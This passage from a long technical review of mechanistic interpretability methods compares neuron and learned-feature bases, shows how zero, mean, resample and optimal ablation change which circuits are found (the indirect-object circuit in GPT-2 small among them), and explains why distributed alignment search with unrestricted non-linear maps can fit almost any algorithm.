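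An attribution graph therefore primarily describes causes in the substitute, and researchers need to test separately whether it holds for the original network. The Anthropic team suppressed or strengthened features in the original network and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. Such experiments can confirm the links they target, but they don't reveal what the error terms contain.

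Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated one of Anthropic's case studies without transcoders. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Like Anthropic, they used a replacement model with frozen attention, but theirs kept the original neurons and served only to estimate how much each one mattered. They then intervened on the original model. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into the same six groups that the Anthropic team had found in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Only adjusting the "state" group left the top answer unchanged.

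Finding such similar steps in two models, using two kinds of unit, is evidence that the steps are real. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew Anthropic's categories, so the match between the groups is weaker evidence than the interventions.

Arora and colleagues also found that the case against neurons rested partly on a poor comparison in earlier work, between learned features and the outputs of MLP blocks, which mix the neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons inside the blocks instead made circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller. With a better method for scoring importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, roughly matching the autoencoder features. But the connections were harder to simplify, and it took about 100,000 of them to recover just over 80% of the preference.

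### The argument for native neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued more broadly that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence using InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its best-known polysemantic neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which Cammarata now attributes to a V shape that both contain. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but when Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100% of them were.

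Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, because if networks mixed unrelated things for lack of room, the small versions should have mixed them the most. But an image classifier may be a poor guide to language models.

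In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata considers each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job that grew an offshoot, but someone judging only by the texts might count two.

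The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), defines a neuron's role by the circuits it takes part in, and treats the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. Its experiments use Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many MLP subnetworks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations of neurons in these subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. A more demanding test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons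 are genuinely polysemantic.

Reactions to the essay were mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings is currently understood. Both commented before the companion paper came out. The paper addresses Potts's objection better than Hilton's, because an accurate explanation of single neurons can still leave most of the computation unexplained.

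inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, raised a more specific objection after measuring 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in error to 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The result does not show that any single neuron is hard to understand, but it does mean that a causal graph built from neurons may become less readable as models grow.

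Some neurons may have looked confusing because researchers described them by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that contributes to the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's inputs does not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons, so a fact may not correspond to a single node even if every neuron involved is understandable.

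### Where learned features still help

The case for using neurons as units is much weaker outside MLP blocks. Inside an MLP block, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. The residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output, has no such step, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because compression is more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, a causal graph of a transformer needs neurons for some of its nodes and learned directions for others.

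Even where neurons are available, combinations of them can explain more than single neurons do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image classifier AlexNet. The principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations. AlexNet is an old network, so this result may not carry over to the models that Goodfire studied, but it is a reason not to assume that native units are always the more natural ones.

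Which unit is better also depends on what a researcher wants to use it for. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a classifier can be useful for flagging harmful text even if it isn't a node in any causal graph.

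## How does the choice of intervention change the circuit found?

Researchers who agree on a network's units can still disagree about which ones matter for a task. Researchers find most circuits by replacing a component's activation and observing the output. Whether the component looks essential or irrelevant can depend on the replacement value and on how many components they replace at once.

### Activation patching and path patching

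The best-known circuit is for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) relied largely on patching to work out how GPT-2 small does this.

Activation patching takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence. In the corrupted run, it processes a similar sentence that lacks the crucial information, such as one with three unrelated names, and the researcher saves the activations. In the patched run, the model processes the original sentence again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the saved one and lets the rest of the model recompute. The usual measure is the change in the logit difference, which here is the model's score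 for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The swap is the same as in an interchange intervention, but the researcher only measures how far the output moves, without an algorithm that predicts the result.

Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the output depends on the information that a component carries. In denoising, a clean activation is put into the corrupted run to see whether that one component's information is enough to restore the right answer.

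In both cases the change spreads to everything downstream, so a large effect doesn't show whether a head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Path patching separates these routes by sending the replacement value only to the destinations the researcher selects, while everything else receives the original. If the output still changes, at least some of the head's influence travels along the selected route.

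### What each ablation removes

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, which makes it the same operation as noising. In 2024 Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant reduces the network's performance the least.

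Suppose a network adds the contributions of two components and answers "yes" if the total is above 6. One component always contributes 5. The other contributes 2 on 60% of inputs and 0 on the rest. When it contributes 2, the total is 7 and the answer is "yes". Zero ablation of the constant component then reduces the total to 2 and flips the answer to "no". Mean ablation changes nothing, because it replaces the component's 5 with its mean, which is also 5. Over all inputs, the following shares of the network's answers stay the same:

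| Ablation | Question it answers | Constant component | Varying component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component contributes nothing at all? | 40% | 40% |
| Mean | Does the answer depend on how the component varies between inputs? | 100% | 60% |
| Resample | What happens if the component carries information about another input? | 100% | 52% |
| Optimal | How well can the network do if the component is stuck at the best constant? | 100% | 60% |

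Both components look equally important under zero ablation, but only the varying component looks important under the other three. Neither result is wrong, because the network needs the 5 to reach its threshold, but the 5 doesn't help it tell one input from another.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a similar case in a tiny transformer built from a known program instead of trained. At each position in a text, the transformer outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit when they tested three automated search methods that used resample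 ablation, and all three seemed to fall short. Miller and colleagues had the methods test individual connections and compared the results with the circuit that resample ablation requires. All three methods then recovered that circuit perfectly.

They give the same advice for IOI. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who only wants to know how the model chooses between the names. But zero is no more neutral a value here than in the equality network, because later components may rely on the average activation as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason.

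### Causes that single tests miss

Suppose the output is true when at least one of A and B is true, and both are true. Removing either one alone leaves the output true, so a search that removes one component at a time finds that neither matters. Removing both makes the output false.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but there are far too many combinations. Mueller recommends also activating components that are inactive. If the output is "A or B" and both start out false, switching on either one makes the output true, so this test finds both. The test fails for "A and B", where switching on one component does nothing, but the removal test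 works there because removing either of two true components makes the output false.

It isn't clear how often networks are overdetermined in this strict sense. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model, and noted that the effects of several components usually add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect. There was better evidence for what philosophers call preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup produces it only if the first fails. A search can find the main component by removing it, but can find the backup only after the main component has been removed.

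Mueller also warns that even if C depends on B and B depends on A, C may not depend on A. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked, but they don't survive because of the boulder. In a network, a component can strongly affect an intermediate step and barely affect the output. A circuit that includes only components with a measurable effect on the output may leave out the ones that explain how the intermediate step arises.

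A circuit for continuing numbered lists in the small model Pythia 70M contained a learned feature for "what comes next in a sequence", but nothing fed into that feature. Mueller reran the same method, measuring effects on the feature instead of on the model's next word. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in the first layer, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

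### The circuit for indirect objects

GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of indirect object identification (IOI) sentences. The logit difference averages 3.56. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They first found three heads that directly raise the right name's logit, which they called Name Mover heads because they attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it. They then patched the paths into the Name Movers and found S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name. In a further round of patching, they found heads that detect the repetition.

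The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, the team mean-ablated all the heads outside it, using averages over sentences with three different names. Averages over the IOI sentences would have preserved what those sentences share, including the repetition of one name. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

The team expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three Name Movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The team added eight of these heads, called Backup Name Movers, to the circuit, although most of the evidence for their role comes from runs with the Name Movers ablated, a condition that never occurs in the intact model.

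A faithfulness score can't show whether the backup heads belong in the circuit. A smaller circuit without them came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires that the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same heads. Their circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the circuit is missing some of what the model can do.

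Evidence that doesn't depend on ablation also supports the basic account. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that mentions Mary again made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John. This confirmed the prediction, although the team concedes that one could have thought of the test without the circuit.

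### How the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues tested this circuit in several ways. Wang's team had defined it by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated only the connections outside the circuit, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. This is worrying because this test best matches the original hypothesis. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every position in the sentence than at only the specified positions.

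A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. If we average first, the circuit recovers 2/2.5, or 80%, of the model's logit difference. If we compute a percentage for each prompt and then average, we get 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Their scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so their overall score partly reflects errors that cancel out.

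Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies, each of which used a different procedure. A score of 87% from one study therefore can't be ranked against a score of 95% from another. Changing the test during the search may also change which heads and connections end up in the circuit.

The circuit found also depends on the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Franco and colleagues traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into families by sentence template. The same head could play the same general role in two templates while carrying different signals.

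### Different circuits, one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the inference that a model has a separate mechanism for each family of prompts. They held the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and the correct next word is D. The team drew words from four frequency bands and added a control condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted three circuits per condition from fresh samples of words, for a total of 75 circuits. Their search algorithm, ACDC, goes through the model's connections and discards each one whose resample ablation changes the output by less than a set threshold.

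In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 36.6% of their combined connections. Two circuits from the same band shared barely more, 38.5%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on new samples.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, the team started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Connections specialised for rare or common words should have helped much less on the other bands. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

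A test that never finds specialisation would give the same result, so the team also built a task with two real mechanisms. A small transformer had to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six trained models, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Here the circuits for the two cues shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches with the same cue, and the connections specific to one cue did not help with the other.

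This control makes the main result fairly convincing, at least for connections between whole components. ACDC keeps or discards a connection at all text positions together, so it could miss a mechanism that uses the same connections at different positions. I put less weight on another of the team's tests, in which they swapped the model's internal state between frequency bands and found that the output almost always followed the source. They swapped the whole residual stream at the final position, and in three of the five models the best layer for this was the last one. By then the model has mostly computed the answer, so the swap shows that the bands store answers in the same format but gives little evidence about how the model reaches those answers in each band.

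The study also shows how a lenient test can hide such differences. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of any component in it, including connections that the search excluded. In the largest model, scoring the common core this way raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also asked whether the same units recur across examples of a task and whether they differ from the units for other tasks. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as units,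 and once with individual MLP neurons.

| Measure, with the EAP-IG method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but not specific. Ablating them clearly hurt performance, usually more than ablating a random set of the same size and type, but ablating the addition circuit hurt performance on the science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so removing one is likely to disrupt almost anything the model does. The neuron circuits were specific, but hardly any of the neurons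 selected for one example belonged to the circuit for the task.

These experiments used zero ablation, which could exaggerate the importance of general-purpose parts, as it does for the constant component above. But the conclusions held when Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation. In a preliminary test in one model, sparse autoencoder features gave much the same results as neurons.

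Models may well reuse general machinery for many tasks, so the lack of specificity isn't necessarily a flaw in the method. Li and Subramani suggest that the common core deserves study in its own right. But the lack of specificity weakens the case that two tasks use the same algorithm because their circuits overlap. Editing a component to change one behaviour is also likely to change others.

### What single patches leave open

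Circuit explanations often combine effects that researchers measured one at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask when this is legitimate. For example, if patching head B changes the logit difference by 0.5, the effect may be different after a change to head A upstream.

In a simple case, B normally copies A, and both are 0 in the clean run. Two hypotheses about the output are y = A + B and y = A + B + A(B − A).

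| Intervention | A | B | A + B | A + B + A(B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 2 and let B recompute | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Set B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 2 and hold B at 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Set A to 2 and B to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Single patches can provide only the first three rows, where both hypotheses predict the same output. More single patches would not distinguish them, because the extra term is zero whenever A is 0 or B equals A. When A is 2, however, raising B from 0 to 3 adds 3 to the output under the simple hypothesis and 9 under the other.

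Kadu and colleagues measure this directly. Write Y(u, v) for the output with A set to u and B set to v, and let 0 stand for the clean value. Their transport contrast is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

The contrast is zero if B's effect is the same before and after the change to A. In the table, it is 0 for the simple hypothesis and 7 + 2 − 3 + 0 = 6 for the other. It also detects the overdetermined causes that removing one cause at a time misses. For "A or B" with both true, counting true as 1 and using removal as the change, the contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

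Single patches leave quickly growing numbers of possibilities open as components are added. If each component depends linearly on earlier ones, as B does on A here, and the output is a cubic polynomial in the components, single patches leave 30% of the hypothesis space's dimensions undetermined for two components and 71.4% for five. Real activations scatter around such lines, so single patches give some information about every interaction in that space. But in 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, an interaction like the one in the table was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the team patched both sites together as with single patches.

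Kadu and colleagues then measured the contrast in the IOI circuit, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small contrasts. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise, so the researchers treat the whole result as exploratory.

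This gives some support for adding up effects in one well-studied case, but it covers less than it may seem to, because the experiment fixed the Name Mover's output by hand. S-Inhibition heads are thought to work mainly by changing what the Name Movers attend to, and therefore what they output. When that output is fixed, the two heads only add their outputs to the same running total, so one would expect their effects to be nearly additive. The backup heads in the same circuit show that single measurements can be badly misleading when later heads are free to respond.

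### When circuits really conflict

Two circuits conflict if they imply different results for the same experiment. In Miller's example, the circuits with and without the positional connection don't conflict, because one describes what happens under zero ablation and the other under resample ablation. The copying and recall circuits in the two-cue task describe different mechanisms, but they don't conflict either, because each applies to a different cue.

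Many other disagreements depend on how much a researcher claims. When A and B are both true in "A or B", one researcher may report that A is enough to produce the output and another that B is. Both are right, and they conflict only if each presents their own component as *the* cause. The same is true of the 75 copying circuits, so Bayat Makou and colleagues advise against treating any single circuit as the unique mechanism. Exhaustive searches of tiny networks also support this advice. Running each circuit on the inputs used to find the other is a better way to compare them than counting their shared connections.

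Li and Subramani estimated the importance of components with two fast approximations to activation patching, EAP-IG and RelP. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods overlapped by only 23%, while the EAP-IG circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped by 56%. Some of the gap may arise because each circuit contains only the top 10% of components, so a small difference in score can change which ones are included. But both methods are meant to estimate the same effect, that of patching a given component on a given output. Where their estimates differ substantially, at least one is wrong, and a researcher can find out which by actually patching the component.

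## How much depends on the assumed form of encoding?

Patching a single head or neuron tests a causal variable only if the network encodes that variable in one head or neuron. If the network spreads the variable over many neurons, the researcher has to recode the activations before swapping them. This recoding depends on an assumption about how networks encode information, and if the assumption is loose enough, almost any explanation will pass the test.

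### Three hypotheses and the maps they allow

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses about encoding. Under the privileged bases hypothesis, neurons are the natural units, and each variable has its own set of them. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a variable occupies a linear subspace spanned by one or more directions, and single neurons are a special case. Under the non-linear representation hypothesis, the encoding can take any form.

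Each hypothesis permits a different kind of alignment map. An alignment map φ recodes a layer's activations h as an equally long list of numbers φ(h), and its inverse φ⁻¹ recovers h exactly.

| Where the information sits | Alignment map | What a researcher can swap |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | φ(h) = h | Sets of neurons |
| Linear subspaces | φ(h) = Wh, where W is a rotation | Sets of directions at right angles |
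| Any non-linear form | φ is any reversible function, in practice a reversible neural network | Any quantity such a function can isolate |

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* has a small example of why the choice matters. A network has to answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees,

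h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) gets there, with a sum of 1.88.

The proposed algorithm stores the two inputs as V1 and V2 and checks that both are true. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing V1 in the algorithm changes its answer to "true". Replacing h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false". But if we first rotate the hidden units back by 20 degrees, the recoded values are x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first of them gives (1, 1), and after we undo the rotation, the network answers "true". So the algorithm fits the network perfectly under this rotation. The imperfect fit without it is easy to overlook, because swapping h₁ gives the wrong result for only one of the sixteen pairs of base and source, an IIA of 94%.

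### Distributed alignment search step by step

In that example we can read the right rotation off the weights. In a trained network, distributed alignment search (DAS) has to learn it.

The researcher picks a candidate algorithm, such as the B circuit for the equality task, and a layer of the network, then partitions the recoded values. In a layer of sixteen units, for example, four values might stand for B1 and four for B2, with eight left over. In the original method, the researcher sets these numbers by hand, while a later version called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns them during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the leftover values as holding activity irrelevant to the function. That description is accurate only if the algorithm's variables cover everything the later layers need.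 If the algorithm has B1 alone, the leftover values must also carry the information about the second pair.

The researcher then prepares training examples, each with a base input, a source input for every variable to be swapped, and the answer the *algorithm* gives after the swap. The network processes the inputs separately, and φ recodes the activations from each run. To swap B1, the researcher replaces its values in φ(h_base) with those from φ(h_source), and φ⁻¹ turns the result into a new hidden state h*. The remaining layers compute an output from h*.

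Training adjusts φ, while the network's own weights stay fixed, to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(algorithm's answer | h*),

where p is the probability that the network gives to that answer and the sum runs over the training examples. The loss is low when the network confidently gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. Finally, the researcher measures IIA on examples that were not used in training.

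This procedure doesn't check whether the values assigned to B1 indicate that the first pair is equal. As Sutter and colleagues point out, researchers take a low loss as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. But the algorithm supplied every training target, so a powerful enough map might reach a low loss by learning the algorithm itself.

### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

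Sutter and colleagues prove that this problem has no limit if φ can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, at least as far as interchange interventions can show. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
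2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. Every layer has, for each possible answer, some setting of its activations that makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in the equality task, which has sixteen inputs. Suppose a network solves the task and has a hidden layer with a different state for each input. Each input can be read as a binary number, so (1, 1, 0, 0) is 12 and (1, 0, 0, 0) is 8. A map φ can then recode each hidden state as its input's number written twice, once in a slot for B1 and once in a leftover slot. The base (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (12, 12) and the source (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (8, 8). The number in the B1 slot identifies the whole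 input, so a lookup table can turn it into the right value of B1. Without a swap, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and the network gives its usual answer.

Swapping the B1 slot gives (8, 12). No input produces this mixture, so we can choose which hidden state φ⁻¹ maps it to. The source's first pair is unequal and the base's second pair is equal, so the B circuit predicts "no". We therefore choose a hidden state that makes the network answer "no". For every other such mixture, we also choose a hidden state that makes the network give the answer the B circuit predicts.

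We could just as easily "confirm" the rival circuit that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. The slot now stands for whether A1 equals A3. A1 and A3 differ in the source, and A2 and A4 differ in the base, so the rival circuit predicts "yes". This time we choose a hidden state that makes the network answer "yes". We have changed only the map, not the network, the base or the source.

The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The third assumption guarantees a suitable hidden state for every mixture. There are infinitely many, because a small enough change to a hidden state doesn't change the answer, so each mixture can have its own and the map stays reversible. In effect, φ identifies both inputs, computes the algorithm's answer, and picks a hidden state to match, so the network only has to convert that state into the answer.

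The result depends mostly on the second assumption. When a network violates it by discarding information, this can rule out algorithms that need that information. The hand-built equality network is an example, because (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both leave its first hidden layer at zero. With (1, 1, 0, 0) as the base and (0, 0, 0, 0) as the source, the rival circuit predicts that a swap will change "yes" to "no". But the two hidden states are identical, so the swap has no effect whatever map we choose, and the rival circuit fails at this layer.

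Language models apparently don't discard information in this way. Sutter's team proved that transformers with random weights almost surely map different inputs to different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that training by gradient descent preserves this property. The paper also reports billions of comparisons in six language models, none of which found two prompts that led to the same state, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from a layer's activations. The proofs treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so a map used in practice has less precision to work with than the theorem assumes.

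The theorem also doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or whether it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting.

### Experiments on the equality task

Sutter and colleagues compared all three kinds of maps to see which ones training can find in practice. Their non-linear maps were reversible networks. Each step splits the activations into two halves and adds a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same function undoes the step, however complicated the function is.

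They first trained a network with three layers of sixteen units on a version of the equality task in which each object is a list of four numbers. The network answered over 99% of examples correctly. They then tested three algorithms. One computes both comparisons, like the B circuit. Another computes only the comparison for the first pair and does the rest in a single step. The third only stores a copy of the first object.

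IIA for the two algorithms that use comparisons dropped substantially in the third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with reversible networks. A researcher using rotations might conclude that the network has merged the comparisons into an answer by the third layer, while one using reversible networks might conclude that the comparisons are still there in a non-linear form. We can't tell from the scores which conclusion is right, since a powerful map could also rebuild the comparisons from small traces of the original input.

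The algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, with every kind of map. This seems to contradict the theorem, so the team looked for the reason. Among 1,280,000 inputs they found no two with the same hidden state, so information about the first object had survived, but only in tiny differences between states. In the third layer, the closest states from inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest from inputs that disagreed on at least one were 0.015 apart. The map reached over 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but never got above 55% on the full training set. The likely explanation is that a suitable map exists but is too complicated for a reversible network of this size to learn.

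This failure shows that the network had almost stopped distinguishing objects once it had compared them. That was visible only because the map had limited capacity.

The team also applied the maps to networks with random weights, which can't do the task. In the best of five runs, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm with both comparisons. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task. Even a perfect score here wouldn't make the algorithm an abstraction of the network, because the two already disagree without any swaps. IIA doesn't reflect that disagreement if every test example includes a swap. Checking the network's ordinary accuracy therefore exposes these false positives, but it can't expose false positives in a network that does solve the task.

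### Experiments on language models

For indirect object identification (IOI), Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has a single intermediate variable for the order of the names. This variable is true for "A and B … A gave to", where the algorithm outputs B, and false for "A and B … B gave to", where it outputs A.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The small trained models aligned somewhat less well than their random counterparts, possibly because training had confined their activations to fewer directions.

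The 410-million-parameter model started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map, with eight layers, had near-perfect IIA throughout the model's training and even before it began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. The rotations' scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. When the team repeated the experiment with five versions of the model trained from different random starting points, one never learned the task, and another learned it but did not align even with a complex map. The researchers suspect they had not trained the map well enough in the latter case.

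In these experiments the training and test sentences were different, but they used the same names. When the training and test names were also different, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation still scored fairly high. The map for the random model had presumably learned facts about particular names, while the trained model had already computed something about the order of the names that carried over to new ones. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one without restricting the maps to linear ones.

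Another experiment used networks whose algorithm the team had chosen. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in the middle pair and in at least one of the outer pairs. One algorithm, And-Or, follows this rule directly. The other, And-Or-And, checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, then whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate variables.

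The team trained one network to hold the variables of And-Or-And in particular neurons, and another to hold those of And-Or. Without recoding, or with a rotation, each network's built-in algorithm scored about 100% from the second layer on. The other algorithm scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With a non-linear map, the gap between the two algorithms nearly disappeared in the first network, and both scored 100% in the second.

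Simple maps, but not complex ones, found the known answer in this experiment. But the experiment was bound to favour simple maps, because the team had put the variables in separate neurons. A network trained to store the variables non-linearly might well have given the opposite result.

### The earlier debate about probes

Researchers had already argued about how powerful a probe should be, and that choice involves an assumption about encoding. A linear probe can find a property only if a weighted sum of activations reveals it, while a deeper probe may learn to compute the property itself. If different inputs always produce different activations, a powerful enough probe can recover anything that someone could work out from the input, so we learn very little about the network from its success.

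Sutter and colleagues list several proposed solutions, none of which ended the debate. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise. Tiago Pimentel (one of Sutter's co-authors) and others suggested measuring the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov used minimum description length, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of information to extract the property.

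Interventions were supposed to avoid the question of how powerful a probe may be by testing what the network uses. But in DAS, a learned map determines what to swap, so the same question applies to the map. Unlike a probe, the map can't output the answer directly and has to produce it through the network's remaining layers. The theorem shows that an unrestricted map can always do this, because every layer has activations that lead to every answer.

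### When does a physical system run a program?

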